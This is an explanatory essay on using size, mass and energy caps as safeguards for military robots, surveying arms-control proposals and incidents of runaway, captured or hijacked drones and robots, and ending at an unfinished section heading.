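# Limits on size and energy supply as safeguards for military robots

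## What hardware limits on military robots are and who proposed them

Hardware limits on military robots are restrictions set by a machine's physical build, such as its size, mass, or battery or fuel capacity, that software cannot raise. Around 2009 and 2010, a few philosophers, political scientists and arms-control campaigners proposed such limits, mostly to make war between states less likely. The same limits would also restrict a robot that has stopped obeying its owner, because a programming error or an intruder can change where the robot goes and what it shoots at but cannot give it more fuel.

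*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a survey for the US Navy, includes MAARS, a ground robot that weighs about 350 pounds (160 kg) and carries a machine gun. It can drive itself to satellite-navigation coordinates, but a soldier at a safe distance controls the firing. If such a robot stopped responding and drove off, its operator could not tell whether the radio had failed, the program had gone wrong or somebody else had taken control. The owner could send people or another machine to find and disable it, which would bring them close to a working gun, or could clear the surrounding area and wait for the battery to run out. The robot's size would affect the search, and its remaining energy would determine the longest possible wait and the largest area to clear. Because the robot could have gone in any direction, halving the distance it can still travel cuts that area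 to a quarter.

In a paper on the safe design of unmanned weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warned that commanders would feel tempted to risk soldiers to recover a valuable robot after a malfunction, partly to keep it out of enemy hands. A Predator, the American armed drone of the period, cost more than $4.5 million. Sparrow thought cheaper, more disposable robots might put fewer people in that position, though they would probably also fail more often. In that paper, Sparrow recommended reliable robots with robust communications and did not propose a limit on size or energy.

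### Terms

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They exclude land mines because thinking must involve more than a mechanical trigger, and a land mine generally has only a pressure switch. They include the Predator because it handles some of its own navigation, even though a distant pilot decides when to fire. Because robots are powered, they stop when their energy runs out, unless they can harvest more from their surroundings, as solar-powered aircraft do. A robot carrying explosives can still be dangerous after it stops. The drafters of the 1907 Hague rules on naval mines and torpedoes already faced this problem.

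The same authors define autonomy as a machine's capacity, once activated, to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. Autonomy comes in degrees. Even a robot with very little of it can escape its owner's control, because control of a remotely operated vehicle depends on its radio link.

A malfunction is a departure from the owner's intentions caused by a fault in the robot's parts, programs or data. Hijacking means that an unauthorised party takes control by intruding into the robot's computers, sending it false signals or capturing it. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) lists the two as separate worries, and the distinction helps show when an energy limit works. The limit is reliable against malfunction and remote intrusion, because nobody recharges a malfunctioning robot and a remote intruder cannot. It works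 against capture only until the captor finds a charger or fuel. A faulty robot may wander or sit still, but a hijacker will presumably send it where it does the most damage, so anyone calculating a limit has to plan for the hijacker.

The main alternative to hardware limits is software assurance, in which engineers use testing, analysis and mathematical proof to try to show that a robot's programs behave as specified and resist intrusion. In 2008, Lin and colleagues argued that long, realistic testing was a moral condition of deployment, but they did not expect it to find every error. They argued that battlefields differ from test ranges in ways nobody fully anticipates, and that a robot's program may have millions of lines of code, written by a team in which no single programmer knows the whole program.

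The military historian Paul Springer draws much the same line between hardware and software in *Outsourcing War to Machines* (2018), where he separates a robot's external limits, which include its construction, placement and function, from its internal ones. His example is the Predator, whose light airframe lets it fly with a small engine and little fuel per mile, but which carries a very small payload and performs poorly in some weather. Its designers later produced the Reaper, which carries far more and flies slightly faster, but needs a heavier engine and has a shorter range. Designers know such limits from the outset and can change them only with considerable effort. Internal limits come from programming, so an update can alter them quickly, and they are vulnerable to errors and malicious code. Of Springer's three external factors, only construction is a hardware limit, since an army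 can change a robot's placement or function with an order.

The Predator and the Reaper also show that designers can trade one physical capability for another. If a treaty capped only range, designers could carry less fuel and use the saved weight for weapons.

Software also complicates hardware limits. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, pointed out that two weapons with the same engines, hydraulics, armament and sensors may have very different capacities under different programs. Engineers could even develop the better program in simulation and then install it as an update. Sparrow raised this as a difficulty for arms inspectors. Hardware limits can still work, because a battery holds the same energy whatever the program. But they have to be calculated from the most the machine could do under the best program anyone might write for it, which may be well above what it does today.

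### Two aims and two size rules

Hardware limits can help the owner of a lost robot by making the robot easier to find. They can also make it self-limiting, meaning that it loses the ability to do harm after a limited time or distance, even if no one intervenes.

A robot may have either property without the other. The 2008 survey includes a surveillance aircraft from the University of Florida with a 16-inch (41 cm) wingspan, whose wings fold to fit in an 8-by-4-inch container. An aircraft that small can carry very little energy, but it would be hard to spot in the air and even harder to find on the ground. Solar-powered aircraft, by contrast, can stay up for days or weeks. They need large wings to collect enough sunlight, which should make them easier to spot, but they could keep flying long after their owner wanted them down.

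The two aims lead to opposite size rules. A minimum size rule bans robots below a stated dimension, mass or payload, so that those permitted are large enough for people to see and count. It would ban the folding aircraft. A maximum size rule caps the same quantities to limit the harm that one robot can do. It might ban the Crusher, a six-wheeled US Army vehicle of 5.5 tons that carries 2,000 pounds (about 900 kg) at roughly 30 miles an hour and can survive a mine explosion. A regulator can set both limits and permit robots between them. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have each suggested what the minimum might be.

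A minimum size alone makes the energy problem worse, because a bigger hull has room for a bigger battery, which can let the robot travel further. Keeping robots both visible and limited in range therefore requires a separate cap on energy. The useful quantities are endurance, how long a robot can operate on the energy it carries, and reach, the greatest one-way distance it can travel on that energy. Reach is larger than the operating radius an owner would normally plan for, because a runaway robot does not need to save energy for the trip home.

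### Proposals against loss of control

Lin and colleagues discuss loss of control under the heading of robots "running amok" and list several possible causes: a robot's own learning, robots that build other robots without the original constraints, malfunction, programming error and deliberate hacking. In 2008 they expected it to be quite some time before robots could build one another or outgrow their programming, but they treated hacking as a near-term possibility. Autonomous weapons troubled them in particular because these weapons have no human operator. An opponent could stop earlier weapons by stopping the operator, but an autonomous robot lacks this weak point, and armies build it to be durable.

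A robot does still need energy, which could be limited, but Lin and colleagues do not propose an energy limit. When they discuss robots running amok, they consider a kill switch, which would shut a robot down by command, but they fear an enemy could exploit it. They also consider letting robots defend themselves, in part to escape capture, while recognising that this conflicts with a robot's readiness to hold its fire. Self-defence may also hinder recovery, because a robot that fights off people who try to seize it could do the same to its owner's recovery team if it can no longer recognise friends.

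Neither that discussion nor their closing list of workarounds includes a limit on size or power source. Lin and colleagues suggest confining lethal robots to a "kill box", a zone of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. They also suggest letting robots target only weapons and other machines, leaving out self-defence so that robots act more cautiously, or arming them only with non-lethal or less-than-lethal weapons until they prove reliable. The last of these is a hardware limit of a sort, because an intruder cannot fire a cannon that the robot does not carry. But Lin and colleagues offered the whole list as an answer to a different problem, robots' difficulty in telling combatants from civilians.

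Armin Krishnan, a political scientist then at the University of Texas at El Paso, came closer in *Killer Robots* (2009). Krishnan doubted that states would agree to ban autonomous weapons, and thought that checking such a ban would mean intrusive access to the robots' control software and memory. In place of a ban Krishnan suggested these restrictions:

- Autonomous weapons would attack only inside a kill box, which commanders would define by coordinates after reconnaissance had confirmed that it held only military targets.
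- Armies would not use them among civilians.
- Their firepower and range would be limited.
- A safety switch would disable the weapon after some time, or on permanent loss of communication.
- States would prohibit software that evolves or teaches itself, to head off a race between robots and anti-robot robots.

The safety switch is the measure aimed most directly at a robot that no longer responds to its operators. It has two triggers, loss of communication and a timer. The communication trigger works on a robot whose radio has died but may well miss a hijacked one, because a hijacker who steers from a distance is in communication with it. The timer works in both cases. In practice the communication trigger also needs a clock, because a robot cannot detect that a silence is permanent, only how long it has lasted.

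The switch is a hardware limit if it is a separate circuit that cuts the power and has no connection through which the main computer could reset it. If the timer is instead code on the computer that the intruder now controls, the switch depends entirely on software assurance.

The same distinction applies to the kill box. A boundary set by coordinates works only while the robot can determine its location correctly, and false navigation signals are one way to hijack it. A battery too small to carry the robot out of the area enforces a similar boundary without maps or signals. This boundary is crude because it is a circle around the robot's starting point, and the area of a battle is seldom circular.

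### Proposals for stability between states

Sparrow's proposals of the same year had another purpose, to reduce the risk of accidental war. Sparrow observed that a Predator's operators work in shifts, so only refuelling and maintenance interrupt its operations. A state could use such long-range robots to keep a permanent armed presence just outside a rival's airspace or territorial waters. The rival would then have very little time to decide whether an attack had begun, would feel pressure to mobilise early, and might start a war by mistake. Rival robot patrols shadowing each other would create more chances for such a mistake.

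Sparrow therefore thought the obvious place to start was a negotiated limit on the range of armed robots and the length of their missions, to discourage this "loitering". Sparrow conceded that this might be impossible, because range and endurance are a large part of why armed forces want robots at all. Failing that, Sparrow suggested, states could prohibit deploying armed robots in peacetime within a certain distance of other countries' territory. At the very least, they should limit the destructive capacity of the weapons that long-range robots carry.

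In this argument, malfunction is one possible cause of an accidental war, and Sparrow feared that the decisions of autonomous weapons could be another. But the remedy works by keeping armed machines away from borders, and it does not specifically help an owner recover a machine or wait for it to run out of energy. Sparrow also mentioned that American researchers were working on in-flight refuelling for drones. This matters for either purpose, because a small fuel tank limits a mission only if the drone can't refuel in flight.

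The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) set out similar ideas in its *Mission Statement* (2009). The committee's founding members, Sparrow, Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, asked governments to discuss limits on the range and weapons of robots under human control, and on deploying them in postures that threaten other states.

A year later, in October 2010, participants at an expert workshop in Berlin went further and adopted the Berlin Statement by majority vote. They disagreed about its details and the underlying politics, but 21 of them endorsed it by name, including Krishnan and Sparrow. ICRAC publishes it together with its mission statement. The supporters wanted states to restrict the range, payload and endurance of armed remotely operated vehicles, and the number that any state fields in each class. They also wanted restrictions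 on armed robots below a minimum size. The statement contains no figures for these limits and no separate reason for the size rule, though a limit on numbers makes little sense if the machines are too small for inspectors to find and count.

This is the fullest early list of hardware limits, covering range, payload, endurance and minimum size. Its signatories feared a faster pace of war, the erosion of existing arms control, instability between states, harm to civilians and blurred responsibility for war crimes. They did not include hijacking or malfunction among their reasons. The limits on range, payload and endurance also apply to robots with a human operator. The signatories wanted an outright ban on autonomous weapons, the machines that Lin and colleagues imagined running amok. Krishnan's book had instead proposed limits for autonomous weapons.

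Both purposes lead to caps on range, endurance and payload, which is probably why people confuse them, but the caps need to be set at different levels. A limit for stability depends on the distance to a rival's territory and the warning time the rival needs, while a limit against hijacking depends on the distance from the robot to the nearest people it could hurt, who may be the owner's own citizens. Suppose a state bases a drone with a reach of 300 km at an airfield 400 km from the border. Its neighbour has little to fear from that drone in peacetime, but a hijacker could use it to attack any town within 300 km of the airfield.

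The purposes also differ in whether other states have to agree. A state that accepts a limit for the sake of stability gives up a military advantage, and will want proof that its rivals have accepted it too. To protect its own people, a state can fit smaller batteries without any other state's agreement.

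## What runaway and hijacked machines have done

Designers need to decide which failure a limit on size or energy must contain before they can set it well, because a failure may unfold over hours and hundreds of miles or within a second at the launch site. The recorded cases fall into five types: a lost control link, a wrong action at the launch site, capture, remote takeover of one robot, and remote takeover of many robots at once. In most of the well-documented cases, an aircraft lost contact with its operators and kept flying.

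### Lost links

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Grumman F6F-5K Hellcat from Point Mugu, on the Californian coast. The Hellcat was a full-sized Second World War fighter converted to fly by radio control as a target for missile tests, and the Navy had painted it bright red to make it easy to see. It was supposed to fly out over the Pacific, but it stopped responding and turned towards Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* gives two possible causes, a failed transmitter on the ground or a failed receiver in the aircraft.

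The Air Force sent up two Scorpion jets, each carrying 104 unguided rockets and no cannon. According to The X-Hunters, a team that searches for old crash sites, the crews first tried their automatic aiming system, but a design fault kept the rockets from launching while the jets were turning. The crews then aimed by hand, without the gun sights, which mechanics had taken out a month earlier. They fired all 208 rockets and missed. The rockets set fire to brush and oil sumps and fell on the town of Palmdale, where shrapnel flew through a house with a woman and her six-year-old son inside. Nobody was hurt, but 500 firefighters needed two days to control the fires. The Hellcat flew on until its fuel ran out, cut three power lines and broke up in empty desert, roughly 75 miles (120 km) from its runway.

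The Hellcat's size and colour helped the pilots find it but didn't help them hit it, and their rockets caused nearly all the damage. The aircraft came down when it ran out of fuel, and it was luck that this happened over desert. A smaller tank might have brought it down sooner, but over a town.

American commanders faced a similar choice on 2 August 2010, when the Navy lost control of an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in Maryland. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* gives its length as nearly 24 feet (7.3 m) and its gross weight as 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg). FlightGlobal (2010) reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter's program should then have brought it back to base, but it flew 23 miles (37 km) the wrong way, into the restricted airspace around Washington. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above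 Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine, and a software flaw made it abandon the routine. Its transponder kept signalling a lost link, so air traffic controllers knew it was out of contact with its operators.

The operators switched to a second control station, regained control after 20 minutes and landed the helicopter safely. Meanwhile, according to DefenceTalk's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), senior officers discussed whether to shoot it down or, in the words of Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who commanded US air defences, "let it run out of gas and hopefully crash in a farmer's field". Winnefeld did not want to shoot it down over a populated area, and said the military had not come close to doing so.

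The Navy said the Fire Scout never came within 40 miles (64 km) of Washington. If it covered its 23 miles in those 20 minutes, it was flying at about 70 miles an hour and could have reached the city in another 35 minutes. At that speed, the whole trip from the base would have taken under an hour, less time than the helicopter had already flown when the link failed. Any tank that held enough fuel for the test flight therefore held enough to reach Washington from takeoff. To protect the city with a fuel limit, the Navy would have had to fly shorter tests or hold them farther away.

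A drone that loses contact with its operators can fly far beyond its published range. In 2017, US Army soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched a Shadow, a surveillance aircraft weighing 450 pounds (204 kg) with a 20-foot (6 m) wingspan, and lost contact with it almost at once. It flew about 632 miles (1,017 km). Stars and Stripes gives the Shadow's range as about 77 miles, and CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* gives 134. The 77-mile figure was the reach of the control station's radio, not the distance the aircraft could fly.

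The Army searched near the base, found nothing and concluded that the Shadow had probably disintegrated there. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, with a wing missing. Analysts from the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, used radar data to trace its flight as far as the Colorado border, which it reached after about 400 miles and five hours ten minutes. At that speed the whole flight would have taken a little over eight hours. The Army put the Shadow's endurance at eight or nine hours, so it probably came down with little fuel left. Strong winds from the south-west may also have carried it further than its fuel alone would have. A search based on how far the Shadow could fly would have had to cover more than 60 times the area of one based on radio range.

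The case that could have done the most harm is also the hardest to classify. On the night of 10 March 2022 a Tu-141, a Soviet-built reconnaissance drone, crashed in Zagreb, a few kilometres from the centre. It was 14 metres long and weighed more than six tonnes, according to SpaceWar's *Drone that crashed in Zagreb carried a bomb* (2022). It had come from Ukraine, spending under three minutes over Romania, about 40 over Hungary and almost seven over Croatia. The Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Banožić and Admiral Hranj on the crash* (2022) gives its speed over Croatia as 700 km/h and its altitude as 1,300 metres. If it held that speed throughout, it flew more than 550 km over three NATO countries.

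Croatia first said the drone had crossed Hungary undetected, but The Aviationist (2022) later noted that Romania and Hungary had both detected it. Euronews (2022) reported that NATO said its air defences had tracked the flight, and that Croatian officials complained nobody had told them. No one tried to stop the drone. It exploded beside housing for 4,500 students, injuring nobody but damaging parked cars. The government's early count was about 40 cars, and a later count was nearly 100.

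The Croatian Government first said that the drone that crashed in Zagreb had run out of fuel (*This kind of incident cannot happen again, closer cooperation is needed*). A month later, investigators said that it had begun an automatic landing, which failed because its main parachute was not properly connected (N1, *Prosecutor's office*, 2022). The engine was off at impact, and the drone carried a bomb containing an explosive that they could not identify. The chief air force investigator said that the start of the landing sequence depended on the amount of fuel, the distance flown and preset values, but the crash had destroyed the flight data. Prosecutors could not say whether Zagreb was the target, and Ukraine and Russia each denied launching the drone (RFE/RL, *Drone That Crashed Last Month In Zagreb Was Carrying Explosives, Investigators Say*), so it is not certain that it went astray.

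Whatever the people who launched the drone intended, it ended its flight over Croatia's capital with a live bomb on board. A tighter fuel limit could have kept it out of Croatia, but it would then have come down somewhere else, perhaps in Hungary.

Stray and hostile drones have since become a regular problem on NATO's eastern border. By July 2026, Romania's defence ministry had counted 33 incursions by Russian drones since February 2022, 18 of them in 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). In May 2026 a Russian Geran-2, a single-use attack drone, struck a tenth-floor apartment in the Romanian city of Galați. The ministry identified the drone from its wreckage (Romanian Ministry of National Defence, *Press release No. 112*, 2026). Ten days before the strike, a drone, probably Ukrainian, had entered Estonia from Russia while Russian forces were jamming satellite navigation and broadcasting false signals.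 An F-16 destroyed it with a single missile (Estonian Defence Forces, *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*, 2026).

Interceptors have improved since 1956, so a detectable robot is easier to stop than the Hellcat was. But the F-16s over Estonia were already in the air on a training flight. A defender without a fighter nearby has to wait for one, and limiting a robot's size does not shorten that wait.

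### Wrong action at the launch site

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister described the accident to parliament (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung fully to the left and fired along the line of guns.

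The press first reported that a computerised gun had fired hundreds of shells, emptying its magazines. The minister instead described a burst of 15 to 20 shots lasting less than a second, and *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. Either burst was too short for the crews to react.

No limit on running time could have helped, and neither could a realistic limit on ammunition. Each magazine could hold 137 rounds, but the gun did all its harm with at most 20, and a magazine small enough to prevent the deaths would have made the gun useless.

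The accident is also a poor example of a robot departing from its program. The crews had set the guns to manual, a mode in which the crew aims at the target and then clamps the barrel in place. In the electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within preset boundaries. A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical break between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, and found no fault in the software. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the board also found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A similar pin had already failed in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

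Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that end-stops would have prevented the accident. These are mechanical blocks that keep a gun from turning outside a chosen arc, and Young said they would also have cut the mounting's electrical and hydraulic power. From the information available, he believed they were not in place. An end-stop is also a hardware limit, but it restricts direction instead of size or energy, and it takes effect at the moment the gun starts to swing. Intruders can't reprogram a mechanical part, but it can still wear out or break, as the sheared pins show, so mechanical safeguards need inspection.

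### Capture

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret jet-powered surveillance drone designed to evade radar. Both governments said its operators had lost control of it, but they gave different reasons. Iran's armed forces said their electronic warfare unit had taken control of it and steered it to the ground. They had detected it over Kashmar, about 140 miles (225 km) from the Afghan border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian TV shows images of ‘downed’ U.S. drone* (2011).

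An Iranian engineer gave a more detailed account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, the drone's underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

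American officials told Good Morning America that the drone had malfunctioned over western Afghanistan and glided into Iran, and that it had not landed intact. A Pentagon spokesman said there was no sign of hostile activity. According to Dawn (2011), part of the case for a malfunction was that the drone's program should have returned it to base when its data link failed.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because in the Iranian account the drone did head for its home base but had the wrong location for it. However, The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) notes that a drone of this kind would normally circle until its link returned, and would not land by itself. If so, false position signals alone would not explain a landing with so little damage. A simple failure of the lost-link routine is also plausible, and the public evidence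 does not settle which explanation is right. Fern and colleagues, in a paper on contingency planning for unmanned aircraft, cite both the RQ-170 and the Fire Scout as aircraft that did not follow their lost-link procedures as their crews expected.

Iran ended up with the drone on either account, so the difference between them matters less to a designer than it might seem. A limit on range could have prevented this only by making the drone unable to reach Iran, and it would then have been useless for watching the country. If the drone glided across the border with its engine dead, a smaller fuel tank might not have kept it out of the country either. Gliding 140 miles from 50,000 feet requires moving forward about 15 miles for each mile of descent, which is demanding but possible for an efficient airframe.

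When the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel drone in Iran, the recorded harm was the loss of secret technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* reported that American officials considered going in to destroy the drone. Sparrow had warned about this temptation to risk people for a valuable machine.

In 2019 an Iranian commander claimed that Iran had taken control of seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq and monitored their video. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) notes that insurgents in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from American drones in 2008. Someone can receive a drone's video without controlling its flight, so footage alone is poor evidence of a hijacking.

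### Remote takeover of one robot or many

The clearest recent evidence that robots can be taken over remotely comes from security researchers' tests of commercial robots and from one accident with household machines. No robot fired on people in these cases, but some of the same weaknesses could matter in military robots.

In September 2025 researchers published a wireless flaw in four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an intruder complete access to a robot, which could then infect other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range on its own. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a teardown and software analysis of one Unitree model, found that the robot could also secretly collect data and serve as a base for attacks on other computer systems. Limiting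 how far a robot can travel does little to prevent these last two dangers, because neither requires it to move.

Military users are also exposed. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a Spanish cybersecurity agency disclosed several significant vulnerabilities in a robot that allied forces use for reconnaissance and for guarding perimeters. The robot's owners cannot rule out a takeover, although the vulnerabilities do not prove that anyone has exploited them.

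Early in 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's robot vacuums. He only wanted to steer a new DJI vacuum with a game controller, according to Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026). The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that about 7,000 devices were affected worldwide. The flaw allowed remote control and live access to cameras and microphones until DJI fixed it.

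A remote intruder usually cannot recharge a robot, but many robot vacuums drive back to a dock and charge themselves. An intruder who controls one can keep recharging it, so the battery limits the length of each trip but not the total time the intruder can use the robot. For an energy limit to work on a military robot, charging has to require a person, or at least a switch that the robot's own computer cannot operate.

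Energy limits also protect less well when many robots fail together. Each robot can still travel only as far as its energy supply allows, but an owner who could send a team after one robot may not have enough teams for a hundred. A cap on robot size might make this worse if an army responds by buying more small robots with the same software and the same flaw.

### Which failure to design for

The table groups the cases by type. Its entries for the lost-link cases are based on the assumption that the owner could have accepted a shorter mission, which was not always true.

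| Failure type | Cases | Would an energy limit have helped? | Would a size limit have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Hellcat, Fire Scout, Shadow; possibly the Tu-141 | Yes, if reach was shorter than the distance to people; it would not have chosen a safe place to crash | A minimum size helps searchers and interceptors; a maximum size reduces crash damage |
| Wrong action at the launch site | South African gun | No, the harm took two seconds at most | No realistic limit; end-stops might have prevented it |
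| Capture | RQ-170 | Only by keeping the drone too far away to do its job | Little; a smaller robot might give the captor less |
| Remote takeover of one robot | Flaws in four-legged and humanoid robots | Yes against physical harm, if the robot cannot recharge itself; no against spying | A maximum size limits the harm; a minimum size makes the robot easier to find |
| Takeover of many robots | Robot vacuums; the Unitree flaw that spreads between robots | Partly; it bounds the area but not the number of robots | A maximum size limits the harm per robot but may encourage larger fleets |

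An energy limit has to account for hijackers, and the most useful case to design for is a remote takeover that begins with a full battery or tank. A full tank is a reasonable assumption, since the Hellcat and the Shadow both went astray soon after takeoff. Where robots share software, the designer should assume that several leave the depot together. Failures like the one at Lohatla need separate measures, such as installing end-stops and keeping people out of the line of fire.

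### Gaps in the record

These cases show what can happen but not how often. The Register describes lost links as routine and says they seldom have serious consequences. An aircraft that circles for ten minutes and reconnects does not make the news, but the Fire Scout did because it flew towards Washington. Near misses on remote test ranges or in wars also mostly go unreported. The published cases therefore overstate the share of lost links that end badly and understate the number of close calls.

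No one publishes the total hours that military robots have operated, so the incidents can't be turned into a rate. The partial figures are hard to compare. The Fire Scout fleet had flown just over 1,000 hours when one of its helicopters strayed. The U.S. Army's *Shadow UAS retires after decades of service* reports more than 40,000 flight hours and 21,000 sorties for the Shadow, but the article is about the training unit at Fort Huachuca, and the total may cover only flights there. One known runaway for each aircraft is too few to show which was safer.

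Little information may become public even after a serious accident. The South African defence ministry confirmed that it had a completed report on the Lohatla deaths, but an opposition politician was still calling for its release, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. Governments may also miss some incidents. Romania's defence ministry counted 50 finds of drones or fragments on Romanian soil but only 33 incursions. Some of the extra finds may be debris from drones destroyed over Ukraine, and one drone can leave wreckage in several places, but some drones may have crossed the border undetected.

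All the machines described here that travelled far out of control were also aircraft, and there is no comparable case of a ground or sea robot. Aircraft cover more distance and crash in public, while a ground robot that stalls on a training area may appear only in a maintenance log.

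## Choosing a size limit

Most proposals to limit the size of military robots call for a minimum size. Jürgen Altmann has argued since 2001 for a ban on very small robots, and Stuart Russell has described a similar rule for autonomous weapons. Both worried mainly about machines that an attacker could hide, smuggle and release in large numbers. An owner who worries about losing control of a robot has more reason to want a maximum size.

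### Altmann's ban on very small robots

Altmann first recommended the ban in 2001, in a study of possible military uses of miniature sensors, motors and other microsystems. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) put the size limit somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 m. States would prohibit mobile robots smaller than this on land, in water and in the air. The ban would apply to civilians as well as armed forces, and to both armed and unarmed robots. It would also cover insects and other small animals that engineers had partly turned into machines.

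The main reason for a minimum size was that small robots are easy to hide and that an army or a terrorist group could use them in very large numbers. Altmann thought armed forces would lose little by giving them up, because tiny robots are slow, cannot go far and carry almost nothing. Larger machines are better at watching a battlefield from the air, finding mines and rescuing the wounded.

The ban covers unarmed robots because a weapon may be hard to recognise on a very small machine, and an owner could arm a robot after the inspection without changing its appearance much. An inspector also can't tell from the outside how autonomous a robot's program is, but anyone can check whether the robot moves and how long it is.

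Altmann's limit of 0.2 to 0.5 m has two practical reasons behind it. In 2005 the crewless weapons already in service, such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, were all longer than 1 m, so a limit below that would not force any army to scrap equipment. A 20 cm robot is also large enough for inspectors to examine by eye. Neither reason concerns how much harm a robot can do or how far away a searcher could spot it. The US Army's lost Shadow had a wingspan of 6 m, and it still took nine days for a hiker to come across it. A robot just over Altmann's limit would be far harder to find on the ground, though this example does not show whether radar would detect one in the air.

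Altmann found few civilian jobs that require a robot below the size limit. States could permit limited numbers for exploring other planets and searching collapsed buildings. Robots for surgery and for inspecting narrow pipes could stay legal as long as they could not move freely or act on their own. Manufacturers would stop making toy robots shorter than about 20 cm, and hobbyists could use robots below the limit only in their homes or laboratories. Altmann did not expect massive opposition from the toy industry.

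The proposal has since become narrower. The Berlin Statement of 2010, which Altmann helped to draft, asked for restrictions only on armed robots below a minimum size. In 2013 Altmann again called for a ban on all robots smaller than 0.2–0.5 m, armed or not. But Altmann and Suter (2023), in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, applied the minimum only to weapons. They suggested three thresholds, each a fallback in case states rejected the one before:

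- 2 m for armed drones, measured by wingspan, length or overall rotor diameter, and a diameter of 69 mm for missiles
- 0.2 m for armed drones and 40 mm for missiles
- 0.1 m for armed drones and 20 mm for missiles

The last of these would rule out insect-like drones and pencil-sized missiles, but Altmann and Suter did not think it would do much to restrain terrorists.

Altmann and Suter also gave the minimum size a lower priority. It comes fourth in their list of five measures, after a ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control, a ban on swarms of autonomous weapons, and limits on other armed swarms, and before a cap on the number of small drones and missiles. They wanted prohibitions to apply regardless of size wherever possible, since they considered larger drones and missiles the bigger problem. The minimum size, Altmann's original idea, had become a fallback in case states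 would not agree to more.

### Russell's minimum weight and payload

In a 2022 essay, Russell describes a meeting in late 2019 at the Boston home of Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist. The guests included supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, some from military and diplomatic backgrounds. After a debate that seemed to be getting nowhere, they began to consider a compromise in which states would ban autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would rule out small weapons designed to kill individual people but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

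Russell was concerned about scale because autonomous weapons do not each need an operator, so an attacker can release as many as it can afford. A lethal quadcopter, a small helicopter with four rotors, could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill at close range with three grams of explosive. Russell estimated that a million of them would fit in a shipping container. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he mentioned a payload of 5 or 20 kg as a possible threshold, though only as examples.

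Russell's precedent for such a rule is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that exploded after entering its victim, and Russia's diplomats feared it would start an arms race. They called a conference, which banned explosive projectiles with a total weight of less than 400 grams. Armies could keep large shells for destroying buildings, but they had little need for exploding bullets, since an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action.

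Russell writes that the ban still holds, at least approximately. The taboo on exploding bullets has lasted better than the 400-gram limit, since armed forces now routinely use explosive cannon shells and grenades that weigh much less than that. The declaration shows that states can agree on a weight limit that anyone can check with scales. It is weaker evidence that they would accept one for drones, because the weapon they gave up in 1868 had little military value and small drones have a great deal.

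Russell thought a partial ban would be better than nothing but far from ideal. It would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to build cheaper and more agile weapons would put constant pressure on the threshold, and a black market would probably develop. Russell attributed part of the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to their moral simplicity. The chemical ban even forbids the wartime use of irritants that many countries let their police use at home.

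The objection about machines that decide whom to kill applies to a treaty on autonomous weapons. It is weaker against a size limit for all armed robots, including remotely controlled ones, because such a limit does not endorse any particular way of choosing targets. The worry about pressure on the threshold applies to both. Altmann and Suter's three figures for drones run from 0.1 to 2 m, a factor of 20, and no physical boundary in that range makes one of them the obvious limit. Buyers may not need a black market, since many small drones are legally on sale to anyone.

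Russell does not report that the group agreed on the compromise. In October 2019, experts with differing views on autonomous weapons published a joint policy roadmap, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. Its opening paragraph describes proposals ranging from a binding treaty to better compliance with existing law, and does not mention size. The roadmap may have come from a different group. In 2021 and 2022, Russell was still presenting the size threshold as a possible tactic, not a settled position.

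### How payload depends on length

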